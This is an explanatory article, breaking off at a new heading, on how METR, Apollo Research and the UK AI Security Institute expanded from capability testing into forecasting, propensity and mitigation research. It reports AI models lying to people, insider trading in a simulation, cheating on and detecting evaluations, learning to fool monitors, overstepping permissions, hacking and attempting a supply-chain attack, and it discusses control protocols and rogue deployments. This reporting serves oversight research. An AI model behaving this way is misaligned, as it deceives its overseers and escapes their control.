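# How AI evaluation organizations moved into forecasting, propensity and mitigation research

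## What outside evaluators were founded to do

Third-party AI evaluators are organizations outside the companies that build AI models. They test those models or review the companies' claims about the models' safety. Three of the most prominent are METR, a research group in Berkeley, California; Apollo Research, which started in London; and the AI Security Institute, a part of the UK government. All three became known for testing the capabilities of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day. By 2026 they were also forecasting how fast those capabilities would grow, studying whether models are inclined to misbehave, and helping to design or test protections.

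An organization that helps develop protections as well as testing models may end up evaluating its own work. Suppose it finds deception in a model and helps the developer reduce it through training. Some months later, the same people test the developer's next model for deception. They know the problem better than almost anyone else outside the company, but they also have an interest in the result, because a low rate of deception would suggest that their remedy worked. In auditing ethics, this position is known as self-review and counts as a threat to independence.

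### Four kinds of work

A company might let an AI coding agent, which writes and runs software with little supervision, work on a network where it can access passwords and access keys. If the agent copied these credentials to an outside server, whoever controlled that server could log in to the company's systems.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. To find out whether the agent can steal the keys, testers would build a replica of the network with dummy keys, tell the agent outright to steal them, and give it the tools it needs. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK body was then called, described a similar test by METR in a paper on the institute's approach to evaluations. The agent's only input was an instruction to steal the login details of a volunteer university student. It planned a phishing attack, a scam that tricks someone into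 revealing such details. In one run it researched the student accurately and drafted the email, but it failed to finish setting up an account to send it from or a fake university website.

Forecasters estimate when the agent will succeed by giving the same tasks to successive models and extending the trend. The Institute's own researchers had tried this on a small scale with 101 microbiology questions. Language models' accuracy on them rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The Institute concluded from such results that future models would probably be much more capable in the areas it cared about. The figures cover one subject over two years, and the conclusion depends on progress continuing.

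A propensity evaluation tests what a model is inclined to do when it has a choice. To find out whether an agent that can steal credentials will do so, testers would assign it an ordinary programming job, leave credentials where it will come across them, and say nothing about theft. Apollo Research built a propensity test around a simulated stock trader. The model managed a portfolio for a fictional company, was told that insider trading was illegal, and received messages warning that the firm might go bankrupt. A simulated colleague then gave it an inside tip about a merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and when its manager asked about the tip, it often lied. The Institute cautioned that this was a single example and did not measure how often such behavior would occur in real use.

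Mitigation covers anything that lowers the chance or size of harm, and a single such measure is called a safeguard. The company could train the agent not to touch credentials, have a second program monitor its actions, or keep the credentials out of its reach. An evaluator can try to break a safeguard or help build it, but only helping to build it gives the evaluator a stake in the outcome. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested a simple form of monitoring for the UK institute's demonstrations, in which a weaker model checked a stronger model's code for security holes the stronger model had inserted on purpose. The weaker model missed them about half the time.

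The Institute presented work of all four kinds in its February 2024 paper, although it defined evaluations there as "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system". That definition was already too narrow to describe what evaluators did.

### The founding aims

METR began in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In a hiring post, the center described a new team "building capability evaluations (and in the future, alignment evaluations)". Alignment evaluations are roughly what the field now calls propensity evaluations. Beth Barnes led the team, which wanted measures that developers could use in commitments. A company whose model passed a certain level of capability would commit not to train a larger one until it had reached a certain level of alignment. The team also planned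 to forecast how dangerous the next generation of models would be, and to check its methods by predicting the properties of past generations from earlier ones.

The team, then called ARC Evals, began by testing capabilities. It concentrated on autonomous replication, in which a model keeps itself running on rented computers, gets the money to pay for them, and sets up more copies of itself. ARC Evals described the procedure on its early home page. Researchers put the model in a loop that repeatedly asked it for a next action, and let it run code and control a browser. They carried out the harmless actions and simulated the others. If the model wrote an email to a stranger, a researcher received it and replied. When the model got stuck, the team made small changes to the set-up and tried again.

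The first prominent results came in March 2023 and covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Barnes reported that the models could not carry out the dangerous activities the team had in mind but could do several of the necessary steps. In one episode, GPT-4 got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The project later left the Center and became METR. By 2026, METR's home page also listed reviews of developers' risk reports and a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

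Apollo Research focused instead on deception, starting with the first line of its May 2023 launch announcement. By deception it meant that a model "outwardly seems aligned but is in fact misaligned" and hides this from the people overseeing it. This is now usually called scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Apollo divided its program between behavioral tests and interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. It wanted both because it expected that a sufficiently capable model would be able to fool every behavioral test, so evaluators would eventually have to examine the model's internal workings.

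Apollo contrasted this "narrow and deep" approach with ARC Evals' testing of a broader range of abilities. The two differed less in practice, since Apollo's behavioral program also began with abilities. Apollo proposed to split deception into less dangerous parts and test those separately, for example whether a model has goals, whether it can reason about how to reach them, and whether it understands its own situation.

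Apollo also limited its role. It wanted to audit developers from outside, detect deceptive models and keep companies from deploying them. It wrote that the technical alignment problem "still needs to be solved", but did not propose to solve it itself. It did say that good detection tools would give people working on alignment methods better feedback.

The British institute, which succeeded the Frontier AI Taskforce set up in April 2023, had the widest brief. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published that November, gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate models, drive basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its evaluations would cover "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably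 direct, correct or stop an AI system. "Tendencies" here means propensities. The institute also planned to study the limits of safeguards, "research potential mitigations" and work on new approaches to safer AI systems that others were neglecting.

The government also specified that the Institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release a model. Developers would remain responsible for devising technical ways to reduce risk, and the state would supply evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". The Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

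During its first year, the AI Safety Institute also wrote about the role of outside evaluators in general. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists two benefits in a row that show the same tension as the opening example. One benefit is that third-party evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluator is independent and has no conflict of interest. The next is that evaluators improve safety as "a constructive partner" to developers, for instance by reporting an attack so that the company can strengthen its safeguards against it. The Institute did not discuss how closely an evaluator can work with a developer before its claim to independence weakens.

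### Why capability tests came first

If a model cannot do something dangerous, its intentions matter less. A coding agent that cannot find and copy a key will not steal one, whatever its inclinations. This argument from inability is attractive because testers can check it without knowing anything about a model's motives. ARC Evals said the claim that a model cannot autonomously replicate could be part of "a simple, empirically verifiable case" for its safety.

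The full argument has more steps than the slogan. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, laid them out for developers who want to justify deploying a system:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. For the coding agent, a proxy task might be to find one dummy key in a small test network.
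3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of how to do them.

The conclusion then rests on three assumptions that the test results don't establish. Fine-tuning must bring out whatever ability the model has. The model must not gain the ability later, as it learns or as people modify it. And the red team must be roughly as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and AI systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues thought this last assumption was hard to defend, because outsiders keep inventing new scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory.

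Barnes gave a more practical reason for the order of work in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a magazine interview from June 2023. She said alignment was not yet good enough to be a significant factor in keeping models safe. Her team used whatever means worked to get the model to do the dangerous thing, and refusals were seldom much of an obstacle. In that sense, she added, the tests already covered capability and alignment together. She also distrusted good behavior as evidence, and failure at a task seemed more reliable. Testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts that the public will try after release, and a model that recognizes a test might say whatever gets it rewarded or deployed.

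The early plan was to find out whether models could do extremely dangerous things and, if they could, to demand "strong guarantees that they won't". Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals* reproduces this summary from Longview Philanthropy, which recommended a $220,000 grant to the project.

### When the argument stops working

The premise that a model lacks a dangerous capability is false once the model passes the test for it. If the coding agent can find and copy credentials, further capability testing will not make the premise true again. The premise can fail at different times for different dangers. An agent might be able to steal keys long before it could keep copies of itself running on rented servers.

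The argument can weaken earlier, while the model is still failing. A failed test shows only that the testers did not get the model to succeed with the tools and time they had. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and nobody knows how much further those abilities reach. To rule out misuse, evaluators would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. ARC Evals tried to leave a margin for abilities its tests might miss. It let a person choose the best of several actions the model proposed, and sometimes corrected the model's errors by hand to see whether it would succeed if later training removed them. Even so, Barnes wrote in March 2023 that it was "becoming increasingly difficult to rule out" that models could gain resources and evade oversight.

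A capability test also assumes that the model is trying to succeed. The UK institute noted a concern that AI systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tasks, which would make the results an unreliable measure of their ability. A scheming model would have a motive to fail even if nobody had manipulated it. Testers would then need to know something about its inclinations before they could trust its score, so the two stages could no longer be done in order.

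ARC Evals had named the possible substitutes on its early home page. A developer might argue that the AI "is restricted to certain actions" and that strong security stops anyone from stealing it, or that it is demonstrably aligned. Clymer and colleagues call these control and trustworthiness arguments, and expect developers to rely on inability first, then on control, then on trustworthiness as systems grow more powerful. A control argument for the coding agent depends on whether the monitor would catch the theft, so someone has to test the monitor by attacking it. A trustworthiness argument depends on whether the agent would leave the keys alone in every situation it will meet, including rare ones that no tester thought of. Clymer and colleagues judged that it would probably take fundamental research advances to rule out a model that is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. An evaluator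 with only capability tests could report that the agent is able to steal the keys, but could say little about whether the company can safely use it.

### How far the word "drift" fits

METR's founders announced forecasting and alignment evaluations before they published any results on GPT-4. The team's later work in those two areas followed that plan, though it may look like mission drift, more than other evaluators' work does, because the team did little besides capability testing in its first years. The plan treated safeguards as requirements that developers would have to meet. METR's early home page lists security, monitoring and alignment as conditions that a sufficiently capable model might have to satisfy, and mentions the possibility of certifying companies that commit to such standards.

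For Apollo, only a move into mitigation would count as drift. Capability testing was never its whole program, and studying whether models scheme is close to what it set out to do in 2023. Ministers assigned the UK institute some mitigation research at the start, so it can hardly have drifted into that work, though its emphasis changed.

Of the three, only the British institute had a founding brief that clearly included developing safer methods, and ministers still left the duty to reduce risk with developers. In 2023, Barnes described how an evaluator might test a remedy without supplying it. The evaluator trains a model to plan deception in its hidden reasoning while claiming to be nice in its visible reasoning. A developer who sees only the visible reasoning then tries to train the deception out. Finally, the evaluator reads the hidden reasoning, and if the deception is still there, nobody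 should trust the developer's method. Because the developer does all of the repair, the evaluator has no remedy of its own to defend when it reads the result.

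## How METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute changed their work

METR still largely follows the division of labor that Barnes described in 2023, in which a developer repairs its model and the evaluator checks the repair. The other two organizations have moved further from it. Apollo now builds software that monitors AI agents, and the UK institute conducts and funds research into making AI systems safer. All three explained their changes in progress reports, research agendas and blog posts. These documents mix finished work with plans, some of which have since changed.

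### METR

Barnes's team had set out to supply tests that developers could base commitments on. In 2023 the field began to call such commitments responsible scaling policies, and METR now calls them frontier AI safety policies. In each policy, a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and the protections it will adopt if a model acquires them. METR has advised companies on their policies and published a comparison of them in August 2024. An updated edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve companies with published policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to produce one, and four more joined later.

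Every policy that METR compared in 2024 relied on capability thresholds. The capabilities they covered included autonomous replication, the subject of the team's first tests. The policies gave capability tests a practical use, because a company can act on a threshold only if someone can tell when a model has reached it.

During 2025 METR put more effort into measuring how fast models were improving. In March it published its time-horizon method, which measures a model by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled humans. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that it now kept the results on a public dashboard and had tried the method in other fields, including mathematics contests and simulated robotics.

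METR also wanted early warning that AI was speeding up AI research, so it ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The trial covered 246 tasks in the developers' own projects and allowed AI tools on only some of them. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the developers believed that AI was making them faster. METR then ran a follow-up with about 40 developers. By February 2026 it thought that newer tools did speed up the work, but it no longer trusted the trial's design to show by how much, because some developers had refused to take part or had held tasks back, expecting AI to be a big help with them. METR said it would change the design and look for other ways to measure the effect.

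In the summer of 2025 METR also listed a new research area, monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. METR was already using such monitoring to check its capability results. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. In a separate study, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text.

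By November 2025 METR had organized its research into three workstreams, which it described in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025):

- Risk assessment was new as a workstream. METR planned to assess the danger of loss of control at each AI company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.
- Capabilities brought together the tests of autonomous work and the research on how far AI was automating AI research.
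- Monitoring was to measure how well automated monitors catch misbehavior, and how this changes as both the monitor and the monitored model improve.

METR estimated that each workstream could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

The monitoring work brought METR closer to mitigation, in the role of a tester. In one set of experiments, a model worked on a software task while secretly trying to carry out another. Models with longer time horizons were better both at detecting the secret task as monitors and at avoiding detection as agents. In another experiment, METR trained a small model directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, a much larger model, and the small model learned to fool the monitor. Such results can help a developer decide how far to trust its monitors, and METR reports them with no monitor of its own at stake. METR also released a dataset of model behaviors that can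 spoil an evaluation, which the UK institute used to test several monitors.

For 2026, METR also planned to begin work on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's aims make it safe, and to track unintended model behavior systematically. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which runs to the end of February, says it was also "exploring" propensity evaluations. METR thought it would be fairly simple to sample models' behavior with existing tools such as Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing program. The harder problem was that models usually detect tests and behave better as a result. METR suggested highly realistic simulations, though it did not know whether they were feasible. It was also looking into ways to detect, from a model's internal activity or written reasoning, that the model was thinking about being tested.

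METR's monitoring researchers had already started a related project on whether models could tamper with evaluations, for example by deliberately scoring low. They had improved the monitors METR uses to catch cheating in its own tests.

METR published findings on propensity in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which grew out of a pilot exercise it began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To judge whether AI agents would attempt harmful actions, METR collected incidents from public documents and companies' private reports, along with cases of cheating in its own evaluations. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers the period to June. That update lists no alignment safety cases among METR's publications.

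A second round of the exercise was due to begin within a few months, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an interview by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. In the meantime, METR published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's list of featured research dates the investigation to 26 August 2026. This kind of work examines harm that has already happened, whereas METR's founding plan was to find dangerous abilities before anyone released the model.

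### Apollo Research

Apollo stopped presenting interpretability as part of its research program and added forecasting, work on remedies, and a team that builds monitors.

Apollo Research's tests for developers changed first. *A Science of Scheming*, a web page on Apollo's research, lists the evaluations it contributed to companies' system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024, Apollo used 14 tasks to measure abilities related to scheming, such as awareness of being an AI and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For GPT-5 a year later, it ran 26 evaluations covering both the capability and the propensity to act deceptively. Its May 2026 tests of Meta's Muse Spark included measures of the propensity to act covertly and to undermine oversight.

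Apollo also found a weakness in its founding plan to test the parts of deception separately. In a 2025 research note, it reported that its tests of these precursors to scheming had "limited predictive power" for how models behaved in its later tests of scheming itself. Around the same time, Apollo took up forecasting with the paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*.

Half of Apollo's original research program had been interpretability, which was meant to address models that could fool behavioral tests. The Local Interaction Basis, a paper on finding the features that matter in a network's computation, had eleven authors listed on the AI Alignment Forum's page for Apollo Research, including Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. In August 2024 the UK institute named Apollo as its partner for research on evaluations based on interpretability.

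In early 2025 Apollo's researchers published attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for studying how neural networks work. It tries to split a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into components that each perform one recognizable job. The components must add up to the original parameters, each must be as simple as possible, and only a few should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. The method finds those few by estimating each component's contribution to the output, or its attribution. If this worked on a frontier model, an evaluator might be able to find the components involved in deception and see when the model used them. The researchers demonstrated the method on toy networks, which are far smaller and simpler than any frontier model.

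That line of research continues at Goodfire, an interpretability company where Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo and its former chief strategy officer, now leads a team. His team has worked on the same decomposition method and a related one, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The profile confirms his move but gives no date.

*Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes Apollo Research's scheming research, monitoring team and governance team, but does not mention interpretability. Apollo did not explain the omission. Its original argument for looking inside models has hardly weakened, since Apollo wrote in the same update that misalignment will get harder to detect as models become more aware of their situation. It now hopes to address this mainly by learning how scheming develops during training.

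Apollo announced in the update that its agenda had "shifted from scheming evals to the Science of Scheming". Evaluations are now its second priority. They help generate ideas about how developers train models today, but in Apollo's view "they cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo therefore wants to know whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default, and whether attempts to train them away will fail.

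Apollo is concerned about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. It expects that as the tasks get longer, this training may push models toward subtle deception, rule-breaking and gathering resources. A model that understands its situation well may also learn to reason about who is checking its work and behave well for that reason, which Apollo calls oversight gaming. Trying to train out the bad behavior might then only teach the model to recognize when it is being checked. Apollo said it had seen extensive reasoning about oversight emerge during the training of frontier models, which gave it natural examples to study. It is not yet known whether longer training tasks make the problem worse, but Apollo was investigating this when it wrote the update.

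By July 2026 Apollo had published some results from the new agenda. It reported that the kind of reinforcement learning developers use for their products increases reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward. Apollo also continued to test models for developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month. Although evaluations are now a "second priority", Apollo still describes them as central to the agenda.

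Apollo added mitigation to its program. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a joint study of a training method meant to reduce scheming. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By May 2026, it also had a monitoring team, which researches monitors for coding agents and turns them into a product called Watcher that can record an agent's actions or block them.

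Apollo Research's governance team is less of a change from its earlier work. The organization was already giving policy recommendations to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, according to its own history, *About Apollo*. In 2025 it published a "playbook" on loss of control and a report on the risks of AI systems that companies use internally. In the May 2026 update, Apollo also announced plans to open an office in Washington that June and to study how people might hand over important decisions to AI systems.

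Apollo's most recent proposals would change how evaluators work with developers. In four posts on its blog between 29 September and 1 October 2026, Apollo reported on Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate and argued for embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. It argued that the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development and that testing only the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo set out principles and argued for better access, but did not announce an embedded team of its own.

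### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent much of its first year testing models. It had begun testing advanced systems before their release by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its posts. That May it published results on chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, AI agents, and the effectiveness of safeguards. It also worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024.

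By then the Institute was also preparing for models that capability tests could not show to be safe. In August 2024, *Safety cases at AISI* announced research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The Institute did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, so it planned to sketch partial ones and look for gaps.

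One sketch concerned an AI agent inside an AI company that must not leak sensitive information. To justify using the agent, a red team must have brought out its full ability to steal data, the controls must work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer must cautiously estimate the chance of a leak from the test results. Writing out an argument like this shows which experiments are missing, and many of them concern safeguards.

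In March 2025 the Institute announced a larger change. It had spent the previous year building evaluations, it wrote in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, and would "now scale-up its work to conduct and fund technical research mitigating those risks". It gave a reason for each of three areas:

- Safeguards research was to stop people from misusing AI systems or taking control of them. The Institute pointed out that such safeguards are not designed to withstand a model that is itself trying to get around them.
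- Control research was to develop measures that do withstand such a model, for example monitoring by other AI systems. The Institute did not expect these measures to work reliably beyond a certain level of capability, because human auditors would no longer be able to cope.
- Alignment research was to address the models that control could not contain.

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, listed mitigation research under the heading "Solutions", alongside its research on risks. The risk research had also grown to include propensity and forecasting. A team studying autonomous systems was to explore whether models tended toward severely misaligned actions, and researchers in the science of evaluation wanted to predict a new model's abilities before anyone tested it.

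Some teams were to build safeguards as well as test them. The safeguards team attacked developers' protections, including early versions of an Anthropic filter, but was also meant to improve such protections. The control team planned to develop new control methods and test them in ControlArena, a set of test environments it had built. This is a mild form of self-review, because a team that grades its own method in a research paper is not approving a commercial model, and other researchers can check the result using ControlArena, which is open source. The conflict of interest would be more serious if a developer adopted the team's method and then asked the Institute to assess it.

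In a post the day after the agenda appeared, UK AISI's alignment team wrote that no known technical mitigation was reliable past artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The team planned to use safety-case sketches to find gaps in existing approaches, then turn them into well-defined problems for researchers in other fields. The plan required money for outside researchers as well as staff.

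In April 2025, the Institute announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, for research on protecting infrastructure and society from AI risks. It had also set up a Challenge Fund, with grants of up to the same amount for academics and non-profits working on safety and security. On 30 July 2025, it announced a much larger program in *Announcing the Alignment Project*, with over £15 million for alignment research. Applicants could seek money for two kinds of work described in *Our priority research areas*, which were to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

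The UK government also had an economic reason for the fund. At the launch, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* presented the first group of grant holders, who came from eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also supported the fund, so companies whose models the Institute tests were helping to pay for a program it leads.

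The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the project's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely". The Institute gives no reason there, though it expects to make other academic grants. The first round went ahead in full, awarding over £27 million to more than 60 projects in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million.

The Institute kept testing models alongside this work. Its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, drew on two years of these tests. It had also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse, and to get weaknesses in safeguards fixed. In November 2025 it reported on alignment evaluations of three Claude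 models, and in April 2026 on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It returned to forecasting in May 2026, when it found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months. In July its control red team described its first attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally.

The Institute's latest changes followed a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The evaluation was a capability test, but it also produced evidence about propensity. On 1 October 2026 the Institute described new security measures for its evaluations and the work that remained. On 23 October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

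The Institute also moved closer to advising on how companies should develop AI. On 12 October it named the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed and said how it would work with industry to develop them. Two weeks later it published a test of a safeguard that removes dangerous material from the data used to train biological models. The filtering was effective, but further training could sometimes undo its effect.

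The table lists the main changes and the reasons each organization gave. "Announced" marks work that an organization had planned or begun to explore but not yet published.

| Organization | Year | Work added | Work dropped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022–2024 | Tests of autonomous replication; advice on safety policies and comparison of them | None named | Developers need measures on which to base commitments |
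| METR | 2025 | Time-horizon trends; developer trial; monitoring research; risk-assessment workstream | None named | Early warning of faster AI research; need to assess loss of control across the industry |
| METR | 2026 | Frontier Risk Report; research on evaluation tampering; incident investigation. Announced: propensity evaluations, alignment safety cases | Original design of the developer trial, under revision | Models recognize tests; developers held back tasks from the trial |
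| Apollo Research | 2023–2025 | Scheming evaluations; interpretability; capability forecasting; anti-scheming study with OpenAI | None named | Deceptive models may fool the people overseeing them |
| Apollo Research | 2026 | Science of Scheming; monitoring team and product. Announced: research on handing decisions to AI | Interpretability absent from the agenda; evaluations moved to second priority | Tests of current models cannot predict the next generation; no reason given for interpretability |
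| UK AISI | 2024 | Pre-release testing; safety cases; first grant program | None named | Capability tests will not be enough for more capable models |
| UK AISI | 2025 | Larger safeguards, control and alignment programs; Alignment Project; *Frontier AI Trends Report* | None named | Capabilities are advancing faster than mitigations |
| UK AISI | 2026 | First Alignment Project grants; attacks on developers' internal monitors. Announced: best practice for developers | Second Alignment Project round, now unlikely in 2026 | None given for the change to the second round |

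## The case that measuring risk takes more than capability tests

METR is the main defender of the view that evaluators had to widen their work to keep measuring risk. It now describes its purpose as finding out whether AI developers are "on track to lose control" of their most advanced agents. On this view, its newer research on models' inclinations and on monitoring is still an attempt to find out how likely a model is to cause serious harm.

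### Three conditions for harm

An AI agent causes harm on its own only if it can, tries to, and gets past any safeguards. Clymer and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who fails to steal a diamond because he is an infant, is committed to obeying the law, or is in jail.

The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities: that the agent can cause the harm, that it tries if it can, and that nothing stops it if it tries. Suppose Companies A and B use coding agents on networks that hold passwords and access keys. The agents get the same score on a test of credential theft, but Company A's agent rarely breaks rules and works under a good monitor. The figures below are invented and cover one year of use.

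| Invented probabilities | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is able to steal the credentials | 80% | 80% |
| It tries, if it is able | 1% | 10% |
| Nothing stops it, if it tries | 5% | 50% |
| The agent steals the credentials | 0.04% | 4% |

The risk at Company B is a hundred times higher, but the capability score does not reflect this difference. If the chance that the agents were able to steal credentials had been 0.01%, the score alone would have been enough, because the risk could not have exceeded 0.01% at either company, even if the agents always tried and nobody was watching.

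The full argument for the wider work has six steps:

1. An agent causes a given harm on its own only if it can, tries to, and nothing stops it.
2. The chance of harm is therefore no higher than the chance that the agent is capable of it. While models clearly fail the capability tests, evaluators can call the risk low without knowing anything else.
3. Once a model passes the tests, the size of the risk depends on its inclinations and on the safeguards around it.
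4. Governments and the public need someone outside the developer to tell them how large the risk is.
5. Evaluators can learn enough about inclinations and safeguards to narrow the estimate.
6. Learning this is measurement, as a capability test is, because it changes neither the model nor the safeguards.

A critic who says that evaluators lose their independence by doing the wider work has to reject step 6 and show that evaluators cannot study inclinations and safeguards closely without helping to improve them.

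Someone could also reject step 4 and argue that evaluators should supply capability scores and leave the overall judgment to regulators. But regulators would still need figures for the other two conditions, and they would have to rely on the developer's if no outsider produced any.

Step 5 has the least evidence behind it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that arguments based on control or trustworthiness lacked well-established methods and that nobody had tested them in the real world. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (January 2025), Lawrence Chan of METR said he expected developers to go from claiming that an AI cannot do dangerous things to claiming that it cannot do them while people are watching it very closely. Asked whether the field was ready to test the second claim, he said "not at all". The risk depends on the two conditions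 whether or not anyone has estimated them, so poor methods are a better reason to state a wide range for the risk than to leave the conditions out.

Chan supported step 3 with evidence that models were failing fewer and fewer of the existing tests. They reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers are meant to be hard to look up, within a year of its release in 2023. High scores on such a test remove one reason for thinking that a model is safe, though, as Transformer pointed out, they do not prove that it is dangerous.

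Inclinations can also affect the capability score itself. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts:

- If they counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon was about 11 hours.
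- If METR discarded them, it was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400.
- If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In November 2025, METR could still rely mostly on the second step of the argument. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the trend in capabilities to put an upper limit on the risk from models developed over the following six months, and did not assess the model's alignment.

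The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers all three conditions. It describes the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

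METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a group could withstand security measures and monitoring. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which match the three conditions.

**Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure. It also asked the companies what work their agents did. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. For example, they could recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

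**Motive.** Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

**Opportunity.** The most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning had a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. METR inferred this partly from how the models were built and how they performed without written reasoning. The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behavior, but their quality varied, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic had shown that a skilled person could defeat some of them.

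METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Capability tests alone could not have supported the first conclusion, because it is partly about what agents would attempt and whether monitors would catch them. The more reassuring conclusion, that agents could not sustain or hide a large deployment, still depends mainly on the agents' limited capabilities. A month later, METR again concentrated on capabilities in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It thought that limited capabilities did more than alignment to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models, but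 it expected alignment to matter more as capabilities improved. METR's work therefore suggests that step 3 of the argument already applies to small rogue deployments but not yet fully to large ones.

Even METR's finding about what agents can't do required it to look at safeguards, because whether an agent can hide depends on how hard the company searches. METR assumes an active investigation when it offers reassurance about large deployments, but a company has to suspect something before it starts one.

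### Whole companies or single releases

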